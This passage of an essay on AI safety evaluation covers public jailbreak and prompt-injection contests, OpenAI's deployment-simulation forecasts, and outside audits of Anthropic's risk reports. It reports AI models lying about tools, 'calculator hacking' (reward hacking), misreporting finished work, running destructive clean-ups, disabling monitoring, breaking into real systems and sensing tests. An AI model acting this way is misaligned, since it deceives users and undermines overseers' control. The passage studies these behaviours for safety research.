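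That lesson is enough for model testing, which is simpler than the problem Hong and Page studied because testers do not have to improve a shared answer in turn. The group finds every flaw that at least one member finds, so an extra tester adds only the flaws that everyone else missed. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and an expert finds 60 of them. Nine more experts with identical training would find the same 60 and add nothing. Nine novices who each find ten flaws at random would together find about 61, or about 85 with the expert included. But if the novices all found the same ten easy flaws that the expert had already found, they would add nothing either.

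Clones are a less absurd assumption for AI testers than for job applicants, because a developer can use a million copies of one model to search for flaws in another. The copies don't give identical answers, but they share the same training and are likely to miss many of the same flaws.

### Public contests to break AI models

AI companies now run their own bug bounties and contests, mostly to see whether people can make a model break its rules. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of a month-long public contest that the security company Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with 22 models acting as agents in 44 simulated settings, such as customer service and health care. Participants could not see the models' names, got immediate feedback, and competed for $171,800 in prizes.

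*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) covers a later contest on the same platform, with 13 models. The contest focused on attacks that reach an agent through material it reads rather than through its user's requests.

Anthropic ran two tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. In both, participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. The first test was a bounty for invited participants, described by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Anthropic received 800 applications and chose 405 people for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. The second was a week-long challenge open to anyone, described in a post on Anthropic's website, *Constitutional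 Classifiers* (2025).

| Contest | Participants | Effort | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, spring 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | over 62,000 rule violations |
| Gray Swan, reported in 2026 | 464 | 271,588 chats | 8,648 successful attacks |
| Anthropic's invited bounty | 183 active | about 4,700 hours | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge | 339 | over 300,000 chats, about 3,700 hours | 4 cleared all questions, 1 with a universal jailbreak |

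In the spring 2025 contest, about one attempt in 29 succeeded, and participants made every model fail on every type of behaviour they were asked to elicit. Succeeding was much harder in Anthropic's tests. The most successful participant in the invited bounty got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions, even with all their reports combined. In the public challenge, nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days.

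The invited and public groups attacked different systems, so the public's success in fewer hours of work doesn't show that an open crowd is better than a selected group. The prototype in the invited bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a real product, and the public challenge covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic also gave the public an automatic grader to check each attempt quickly. The count of 339 participants is uncertain too, because it equals the number who passed the first question, and others may have tried and failed.

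The invited group did find a problem that Anthropic hadn't asked it to look for. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in Anthropic's setup of the system that let some text through after a classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

Developers have continued to pay for this kind of testing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's public contest between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty that Reflection is sponsoring with other AI developers. Gray Swan relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). To test a newer version of its classifiers, Anthropic used both individual testers, with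 help from HackerOne, and specialist organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*).

### Repetition and expertise

A sceptic could object that people in a crowd mostly repeat one another and that a few experts find the flaws. The contests give some support to both claims.

Many of the 62,000 successes in the spring 2025 contest were variations on a few ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes clusters of nearly identical attacks that worked on several models and for several kinds of forbidden behaviour. The organisers selected 4,700 attacks for a new benchmark, and these made most agents fail at most tasks within 10 to 100 tries. They also worked on models outside the contest. The 2026 contest's figures exclude exact duplicates, but an attack with one altered word still counts as new.

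Repetition wastes effort, but a large and varied public still has an advantage. If 99 in every 100 public conversations repeated what staff had already tried, 30 million conversations would still include 300,000 that did not. When many models share a flaw, one discovery can help every developer that hears of it.

Success in Anthropic's public challenge was concentrated. Only about 1% of participants cleared all the questions, and one entry, from a team of two, achieved a universal jailbreak. Success in the bug bounties was less concentrated. If the curve that Maillart and colleagues fitted to finds per researcher held for everyone, the most productive fifth of researchers would have made only a little over half of the finds in a programme.

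If a developer could identify the best people beforehand, it could hire them and do without the crowd. Suppose that one participant in 339 can find a universal jailbreak, and that nobody knows who it will be. This rate is very rough because it comes from a single success. A random panel of ten would have a 3% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 183 would have a 42% chance. Anthropic's invited bounty could therefore easily have failed even if its participants had attacked the same system as the public. A 95% chance would require about 1,000 people. Selecting for skill would reduce that number, but we can't tell by how much from these results.

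Past success probably helps to identify strong testers. Maillart and colleagues measured the decline within one programme, and a new model is in some ways like a new programme, so someone who has run out of ideas on one model may do well on the next. Gray Swan seems to have wanted both veterans and newcomers in 2025. It offered the ten participants with the most successes a faster route to job interviews, and set aside $5,000 for the first 50 new users to break a model.

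A few specialists are enough to find a flaw when they know what to target and the flaw costs little to find. In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models withstood the tests, and the safeguards of the other two could be defeated for less than $300 each.

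All these contests measure resistance to misuse, so their results are only partly evidence about alignment flaws. The organisers chose the forbidden behaviour in advance, and participants set out to cause it. The contests come closest to testing alignment when an agent obeys a stranger's instructions against its user's wishes, or takes on a goal that overrides its own rules, but even then someone is attacking the model. A model could resist every attack and still flatter its users or lie about whether it had finished a task.

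This difference weakens the case for relying on experts. Breaking a well-defended model takes skill, but triggering the flaw in the distressed-user example does not, so a distressed expert has no advantage over any other distressed user. Experts can pretend to be distressed, even thousands of times with another model's help, but they have to think of it first. They also have to write as distressed people really do, or the model may respond differently.

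## Whether recorded conversations can stand in for live users

A developer with a released product has records of what distressed people have written to it, so it can test a new model on real messages instead of imagined ones before anyone outside the company has used the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this and tests the method on models in the GPT-5 series. If the method works, a developer can have some of the volume and variety of public use in private.

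### How the simulation works

Suppose that OpenAI has one model in public use and is about to release its successor. The method, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, has six steps:

1. The researchers pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the public model.
2. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
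4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
5. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write a fixed grading prompt for each. A grader model then counts how often each kind appears, and that rate is the forecast for the new model.
6. If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers apply the same grading prompts to its real conversations and compare the rates.

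In a simulation built from recorded conversations, the new model responds to messages from real people, sometimes in the middle of a long exchange, and has little reason to suspect a test. This matters because models sometimes detect that they are being tested and may then behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from each conventional test, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). On this measure, recorded conversations are about as natural to the model as live ones.

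### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. About 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of self-harm, and most of the others were alignment flaws, such as the model claiming to have finished a task it had not done.

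They first tested whether the simulation could predict if each kind of behaviour would become more or less common with a new model. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

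Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. All 13 cases concern harmful content, because the difficult prompts did not cover alignment flaws. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were about extremism, where no model had failed the test, so the scores gave no direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7. With alignment flaws included, the simulation was right in 84% of cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

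The researchers also forecast the rate of each behaviour, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. However, a developer can make a forecast without a simulation by assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no more accurate overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and worse on 6 of the 9 whose rates changed less.

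The table gives some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
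| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the researchers forecast the increase almost exactly from conversations with the older model. For the last three behaviours in the table, they forecast a fall, but the rate rose. A developer that has only the forecasts can't tell which are accurate and which are wrong.

The researchers also departed from their original plan for the test. They registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but replaced them on 20 April, after improving the simulation and before looking at the results. After seeing the results, they corrected two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One had weakened the comparison with difficult prompts, and the other had put GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268. In the corrected analysis, the simulation still beat the difficult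 prompts at estimating rates, but only narrowly (p = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues warn against treating this result as confirmatory.

To find out where the errors came from, they simulated GPT-5.4 again on its own users' conversations. If the older conversations had been the main problem, the large errors should have disappeared. Most of them remained, so the cause was probably a difference between the simulation and the real product, such as how the tools worked. Without that difference, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. For two successive models, then, the old users' messages were a fairly good substitute for the new users'.

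Rare flaws are harder to catch. By the rule of 3, a simulation of 200,000 replies has a 95% chance of showing a flaw at least once only if the flaw appears in more than about 1 in 67,000 replies. An audit probably needs several examples of an unknown flaw to detect it. When Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations, they assumed that they would catch any new kind of flaw that appeared at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could be 95% confident of catching every one with a rate above about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. They found no new kinds of flaw.

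A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that methods for forecasting rare behaviour could extend the simulation to rarer failures, but those methods require a description of the flaw first.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, showed a new behaviour in which it used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. A user could believe that the model had looked something up when it had only done a sum. OpenAI classes this "calculator hacking" as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn reward in training without doing what its trainers wanted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, lists the behaviour as "Uses Calculator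 Tool to Avoid Citations". It was GPT-5.1's most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

Prompts that had caught earlier models misbehaving were unlikely to reveal a flaw those models did not have. Williams and colleagues later gave GPT-5.1 the openings of GPT-5's conversations and ran their automated audit on the replies. They concluded that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This method could work even if the original conversations contained no examples of the flaw, because users had already asked the kinds of question that triggered it in the new model.

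This is good evidence that recorded conversations can reveal a new alignment flaw without live users. But it is a single case of a common flaw that the researchers already knew about when they ran the test. They describe the result as "limited positive evidence" of what the audit can detect.

Williams and colleagues did much worse at forecasting the same flaw in GPT-5.4. The rate had dropped to 11 per 100,000 replies in GPT-5.2, and they forecast 1.7 for GPT-5.4. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast and three times the GPT-5.2 rate. Chance can't explain the gap, since 200,000 simulated replies would have contained about 70 cases at the actual rate, and the forecast corresponds to three or four. A developer that trusted the forecast would have wrongly thought the problem nearly solved. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

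OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported no calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's new flagship model. OpenAI had changed the simulation by then. When it simulated the previous model, GPT-5.5, on that model's own conversations, the median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5. The absence of calculator hacking is therefore more believable than the earlier forecast of 1.7. But the changes also made it impossible to check the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly, so the record of tested forecasts had a gap at the most recent release.

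### Simulating work inside the company

Coding agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. A single job can involve hundreds of tool calls, which read and change files outside the conversation. An untested model can't safely repeat the job on live systems, because it might delete or leak something.

Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They started from about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used GPT-5.4, and simulated what GPT-5.5 would have done. The model simulating the tools could consult the original session, a copy of the code from the time of the session, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of network services. The researchers then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. When the tool simulator had all these aids, GPT-5.4 picked the simulated session 49.5% of the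 time, about as often as if it were guessing. When the simulator had none of them, GPT-5.4 did so only 11.6% of the time.

OpenAI used this method before it released GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation, the model rarely took actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling monitoring systems, but it did so more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored real internal use of the model, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. GPT-5.6 Sol could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

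A company can therefore find and measure some alignment flaws in a model that no outsider has used. It doesn't need public conversations to do this for flaws that arise in its own staff's work. But OpenAI cautions that its internal results are better evidence of internal risk than of how the model will behave with the public, because staff and the public use it differently.

Records of public use help close that gap. The company can replay them with each new model without giving anyone else access. Even a closed project could do this if it had logs from an earlier product. Such deployment simulation is now routine at OpenAI, and *How we measure alignment* (2026), which the company published in December, lists it alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

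### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Outsiders can't normally read a developer's logs, but some conversations are public. WildChat is a set of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to let them publish the transcripts. Anyone can replay these conversations with any model they can query.

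Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested how well recorded conversations stand in for live users. They took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. As OpenAI researchers, they could compare the results with the rates in private traffic.

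About 95% of the estimates were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This is imprecise, but the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the estimates could usually separate common flaws from very rare ones. In a comparison limited to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use it to estimate roughly how common a problem is, but not to choose between two similar models.

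GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking when it answered messages from WildChat. It did so about as often as in real use, even though users had written those messages at least a year and a half before the model existed. An outsider with access to GPT-5.1 could have triggered the flaw without OpenAI's logs. The outsider would still have had to recognise it, whereas Sheahan and Carroll already had it on their list.

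Developers usually hide a model's full reasoning from outsiders. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the grading of misaligned behaviour without that reasoning, the average error rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A confident answer alone gives a grader little evidence that the model was unsure.

The estimates were much worse for agentic behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll judged six of the eight kinds of misaligned behaviour most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, misreporting finished work and calculator hacking. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for everything else. This figure can't come from the same calculation as the 3.6-fold average, which includes the same six behaviours, so it is more reliable on the direction of the problem than on its size. The real rates also came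 from ChatGPT, where long agentic jobs are fairly uncommon. The study can't show how well WildChat would predict a coding agent's conduct, and there is little reason for optimism, since most of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

Because the conversations are public, an outsider can also put the same questions to rival companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal something about how a model behaves when more is at stake, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary failures.

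They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model used as the judge may favour other OpenAI models, a risk they call "marking its own homework". Replacing the judge with OpenAI's o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 could share that preference. An evaluator outside OpenAI could repeat the comparison with judges from several companies. An outsider would find it harder to learn whether WildChat's estimates are accurate for those companies' models, because each company would have to compare the estimates with its own traffic. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since its users were talking to earlier versions of them.

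### What a recording leaves out

All of these conversations exist because a model was once in public use. A developer that has never had a public product has to rely on conversations from someone else's users, through a set such as WildChat. Private logs have gaps too. Williams and colleagues excluded people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, as well as Temporary Chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People with very private problems may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat or refuse permission, so the logs could lack some of the variety that makes live users useful.

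Recorded conversations also go out of date. While a single model was in use, rates of misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week than they did between one model and the next, although product updates may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues therefore think the newest conversations will usually give the best forecasts. A more capable model or a new tool causes a bigger problem, because people start asking for things nobody asked for before. The GPT-5 models were similar enough for old requests to remain useful, but Williams and colleagues warn against assuming this will hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

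The recorded users can't respond to the new model. Each simulation of ChatGPT stops after one reply, and any earlier replies in the conversation came from the old model. If a new model's slight flattery made a user more confident in a bad idea, and the model then praised an even worse version of it, a simulation would show only the first mild compliment. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve their forecasts, so the problem may be small for most of the behaviours they tracked. But some failures emerge only over many exchanges, so OpenAI also tests for problems with mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm by having simulated users hold long conversations with the model. These users can react to the model, but how realistically they react depends on how well OpenAI simulates them.

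The grader in the main study was GPT-5 Thinking, another OpenAI model. Because the researchers used it for both the forecasts and the later checks, a consistent grading error could go unnoticed. If the grader missed half of a model's lies in both the simulation and real use, the forecast would look perfect even though both measured rates were half the true ones. Graders may also share blind spots with the models they grade. To detect some kinds of deception, graders rely on the model's written reasoning, so a model that learned to hide its intentions in that reasoning could lower both measured rates.

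An outsider with access to the logs could check the grades by hand. In November 2026, the research group Transluce agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks to examine how well the company's alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Even an accurate grader needs a rule about what counts as a flaw. In one test of GPT-5.5, OpenAI traced a poor score for hateful content to requests to translate such text, which its policies allow. Someone had to read the replies and judge them acceptable. The automated audit can propose new kinds of flaw, but OpenAI's researchers decide which ones to track. Live users can complain about a flaw that nobody has listed, but in a simulation no user sees the new model's reply.

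## How interests affect which flaws are reported and fixed

OpenAI sells the model and employs the researchers who decide which kinds of misbehaviour to track in a simulation. The researchers may be honest, but their employer has a stake in the results, and more conversations with the model do not remove it. The case for independence of interests is that such a stake can influence every decision between a flaw's first appearance and its repair.

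### Where a developer's stake can act

Interests first affect which tests a developer runs. A team with two weeks until launch will tend to choose tests it can finish in that time, so it may miss flaws that longer tests would find, without hiding any results. The developer also controls how much outsiders can test. Before Anthropic deployed Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API and received a small amount of further information from the company. The model did too well for the tasks to show the upper limit of its abilities. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

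Someone then has to interpret the results. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One could blame the mistake or ask why the models carried on. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that such incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

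In a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, Mythos 5 took actions outside a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better when Anthropic and the institute investigated, but that the two disagreed about whether the reason was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. The training explanation suits a developer better, although it could still be correct. Anthropic still criticised Mythos 5, calling its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

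A stake can also affect what the public gets to read. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate commercial reason, but readers can't judge whether the missing evidence supports the conclusions. METR was still free to publish its main findings. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one of them, that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as fast as the year before, which was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

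The last decision is whether to delay a release, as OpenAI could have done with GPT-4o's flattering update. Suppose that a possible flaw has a probability p of being real. Delaying the release to fix it costs the developer C, and releasing a model with a real flaw costs the developer L on average. The developer saves money by delaying only if

p × L > C, or p > C/L

In an invented example, a delay costs $50 million. A real flaw would cost the company $1 billion in lawsuits and lost sales if people traced the damage to the model, but there is only a 20% chance that they would. The company's expected loss from a real flaw, L, is therefore $200 million, and it should delay only if it thinks the flaw is more than 25% likely to be real. If it also counted $800 million of harm to other people, it would delay at 5%. When the likelihood is between 5% and 25%, a company that cares only about its own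 losses will release a model that it would hold back if it had to pay for all the damage.

An outsider who can publish the finding changes this calculation, even if no one at the company comes to care more about strangers. If publication raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 80%, L would be $800 million and the company would delay at about 6%. Widespread use also makes exposure more likely, but users complain after the release, when it is too late to prevent the first harm.

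### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

AI developers and outside evaluators differ in many ways besides their interests, but an experiment in another industry comes closer to changing interests alone. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories must submit an annual environmental audit.

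Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit three times a year, measure the factory's air and water pollution and send the results to the regulator. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile factory cost an estimated 40,000. Some auditors evidently skipped measurements and reported numbers anyway.

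The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left about half of them in the old system and changed four things for the rest:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a factory could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever they reported.
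- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the same colleges also re-checked a sample of factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. The table compares what auditors reported with what the re-checks found. The second row combines estimates from the researchers' regressions.

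| | Old system: auditors | Old system: re-checks | New system: auditors | New system: re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particle readings just below the legal limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
| Readings within the limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Auditors reported about 35% as many violations as the re-checks found in the old system, and about 86% as many in the new one. The proportion of readings that auditors falsely reported as legal fell by about 80%. The new system made r, the chance of recognition and report in the formula for the chance of repair, about two and a half times as high.

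Differences in skill between auditors can't explain the whole result, because 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm, with the same expertise but different incentives to tell the truth, reported higher pollution at factories in the new system.

A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that factories in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had good reason to respond because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst violations. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once at about 10% of the factories.

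Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed. The new fee was almost double the usual price, so part of the improvement may have come simply from paying auditors enough to do the work. Some false reporting also continued, with auditors still placing far too many particle readings just below the limit.

The experiment is most relevant to AI as a warning that outside auditors are not necessarily independent. Even under the old system, all of Gujarat's auditors came from outside the factories. The state certified them every two years, barred them from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row, and could disqualify them for false reports. These safeguards did not outweigh the influence that factories had because they chose their own auditors.

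Other features of the experiment don't apply to AI. Pollution has legal limits and standard instruments, so a second visit could show whether the first reading was accurate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. If a second auditor re-checked an alignment test and disagreed with the first, there might be no way to tell which was right.

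The Gujarat auditors also knew what pollution was and how to measure it, so better incentives led them to measure it honestly and report the results. Changing how an evaluator is paid can't help if the evaluator shares the developer's wrong idea of what deception looks like.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside review of a developer's own safety argument. In August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on models including Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic argued that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, and very unlikely to have a severe, undiscovered misalignment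 affecting all their behaviour. It also expected its safeguards to prevent most catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knew about or that appeared only in particular contexts.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to alignment training and safeguards. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

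They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" because they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. For example, suppose an assessment finds "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A "low risk" result then multiplies the odds that the risk is low by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the assessment gave that result only 10% of the time when the risk was high, it would multiply the odds by 9.5.

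The conclusion also might not hold for a more capable successor, even one that was no worse aligned, because the main reason for thinking the risk was low was the model's limited capabilities.

Three reviewers reached these judgements without any users, so some valuable scrutiny doesn't require many users. However, the weaknesses they found were in an argument, and Anthropic had supplied the evidence. Anthropic had also listed some of the same weaknesses, such as the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believed, but METR's staff put more weight on them. This may be because they were financially independent of Anthropic or because they had different beliefs about AI, and the review can't separate the two explanations.

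METR has also used deployment scale as evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed that the risk was very low but considered several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident that the risk was very low if the model had not already been in public use for weeks. Independent reviewers have less evidence when nobody outside the company has used the model.

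A company can find problems while preparing for an outside review, before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic found the first three of its four break-ins by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained the fourth break-in. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other incidents as serious. Any second search might have exposed the gap, but Anthropic went back through the records because outsiders were going to see them.

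Outside criticism can also change what a company publishes. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported the conclusion of an earlier report on the risks of automated AI research. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report. Neither review shows that Anthropic changed a model.

METR has often agreed with Anthropic's conclusions while criticising the reasoning. It did so in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), where it thought some conclusions might be overconfident, and again in March and October 2026. This could mean that the risk really was low each time, or that METR avoids the most damaging verdict. The second explanation fits less well with METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR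 agreed there that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### When rivals test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic provided a different kind of independent scrutiny in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies turned off some safeguards for the tests and published their findings in August.

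Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. It also found some flattery in every model from both companies except o3. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. Its own reasoning models answered more of the questions but made more mistakes.

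The two companies compete for customers, so each had an interest in finding the other's faults. Yet Anthropic reported, against its commercial interest, that o3 was at least as well aligned overall as its own models. Each company may also have had reason to soften its criticism, because its rival could criticise it in turn. All the models were already on sale, so no finding could delay their launch.

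Both companies relied heavily on invented scenarios and automated grading, and mostly looked for kinds of misbehaviour they already tested for in their own models. The exchange is therefore better evidence about whether a rival will report a known kind of flaw than about whether it will find an unknown one. It also can't show that the rivalry mattered, because no neutral team ran the same tests.

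### How far interests really diverge

A developer loses sales when its model deletes customers' files or falsely reports that work is finished, and a scandal can damage the whole company. These losses make L large in the calculation above. The developer and the public then both want the flaw fixed, especially when customers can easily trace the damage to the model. Their interests diverge most over flaws that harm people other than customers, take years to show or are hard to trace, and over flaws that customers enjoy, such as flattery.

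Amodei defended Anthropic's record by listing safety measures that had cost it money, including strictly filtering biological information, delaying Mythos and supporting California's AI safety law, SB 53. Mowshowitz accepted that these measures were costly, but thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Calvin's competing list included the company's weakening of its commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't show its models were safe. Amodei said the company had needed the flexibility.

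Staff may also care more about safety than many outsiders do, and they know where to look for flaws. Anthropic revealed in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on 133 million contractor chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Ordinary users could not have discovered this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gave the company credit for volunteering alarming facts, including that training had exposed models' written reasoning to pressure from graders.

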